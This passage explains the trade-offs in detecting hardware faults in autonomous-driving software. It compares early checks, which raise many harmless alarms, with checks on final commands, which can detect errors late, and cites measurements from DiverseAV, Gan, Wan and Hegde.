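DiverseAV's data allow a rough estimate of how many harmless errors an early check would flag. Of the 1,500 transient GPU faults, 125 crashed or hung the software and six led to a hazard. A check that caught each of the 1,375 faults that did not crash or hang the software, at the instruction where it occurred, would raise about 230 alarms per hazard. Stopping the car for every alarm could create more danger than the check removed.

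An alarm is much less of a burden if it only triggers a repeat of the calculation. Gan and colleagues reduce the burden further by skipping the check when a later step will mask the error. In tests on four Autoware programs, their method cut the share of errors that reached the commands by about 90 percent, with roughly half the overhead of checking everything. The method predicts masking on the assumption that the program will follow the same path through its code as in the previous frame. If the prediction is wrong, the program may have to repeat part of the frame, which could add a delay just when the traffic situation changes.

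A check on final commands isn't triggered by errors that don't affect driving, which is why DiverseAV had so few false alarms. Waiting for the final command adds little delay within one cycle. In the Autoware set-up that Wan and colleagues measured, planning and control take 37 milliseconds, so a vehicle moving at 33.5 m/s would travel 1.2 m further before the alarm than it would with a check straight after localization.

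Comparing only final commands delays detection much more when an error stays in the software for a while before it changes a command. In the emergency lane-keeping test by Hegde and colleagues, the network was corrupted from the start, but the function did not steer until six seconds into the run, about 1.7 seconds before the car would have crossed the line. A comparison of final commands could have missed the error until then, while a check on the detected lane position could have found it up to six seconds earlier.
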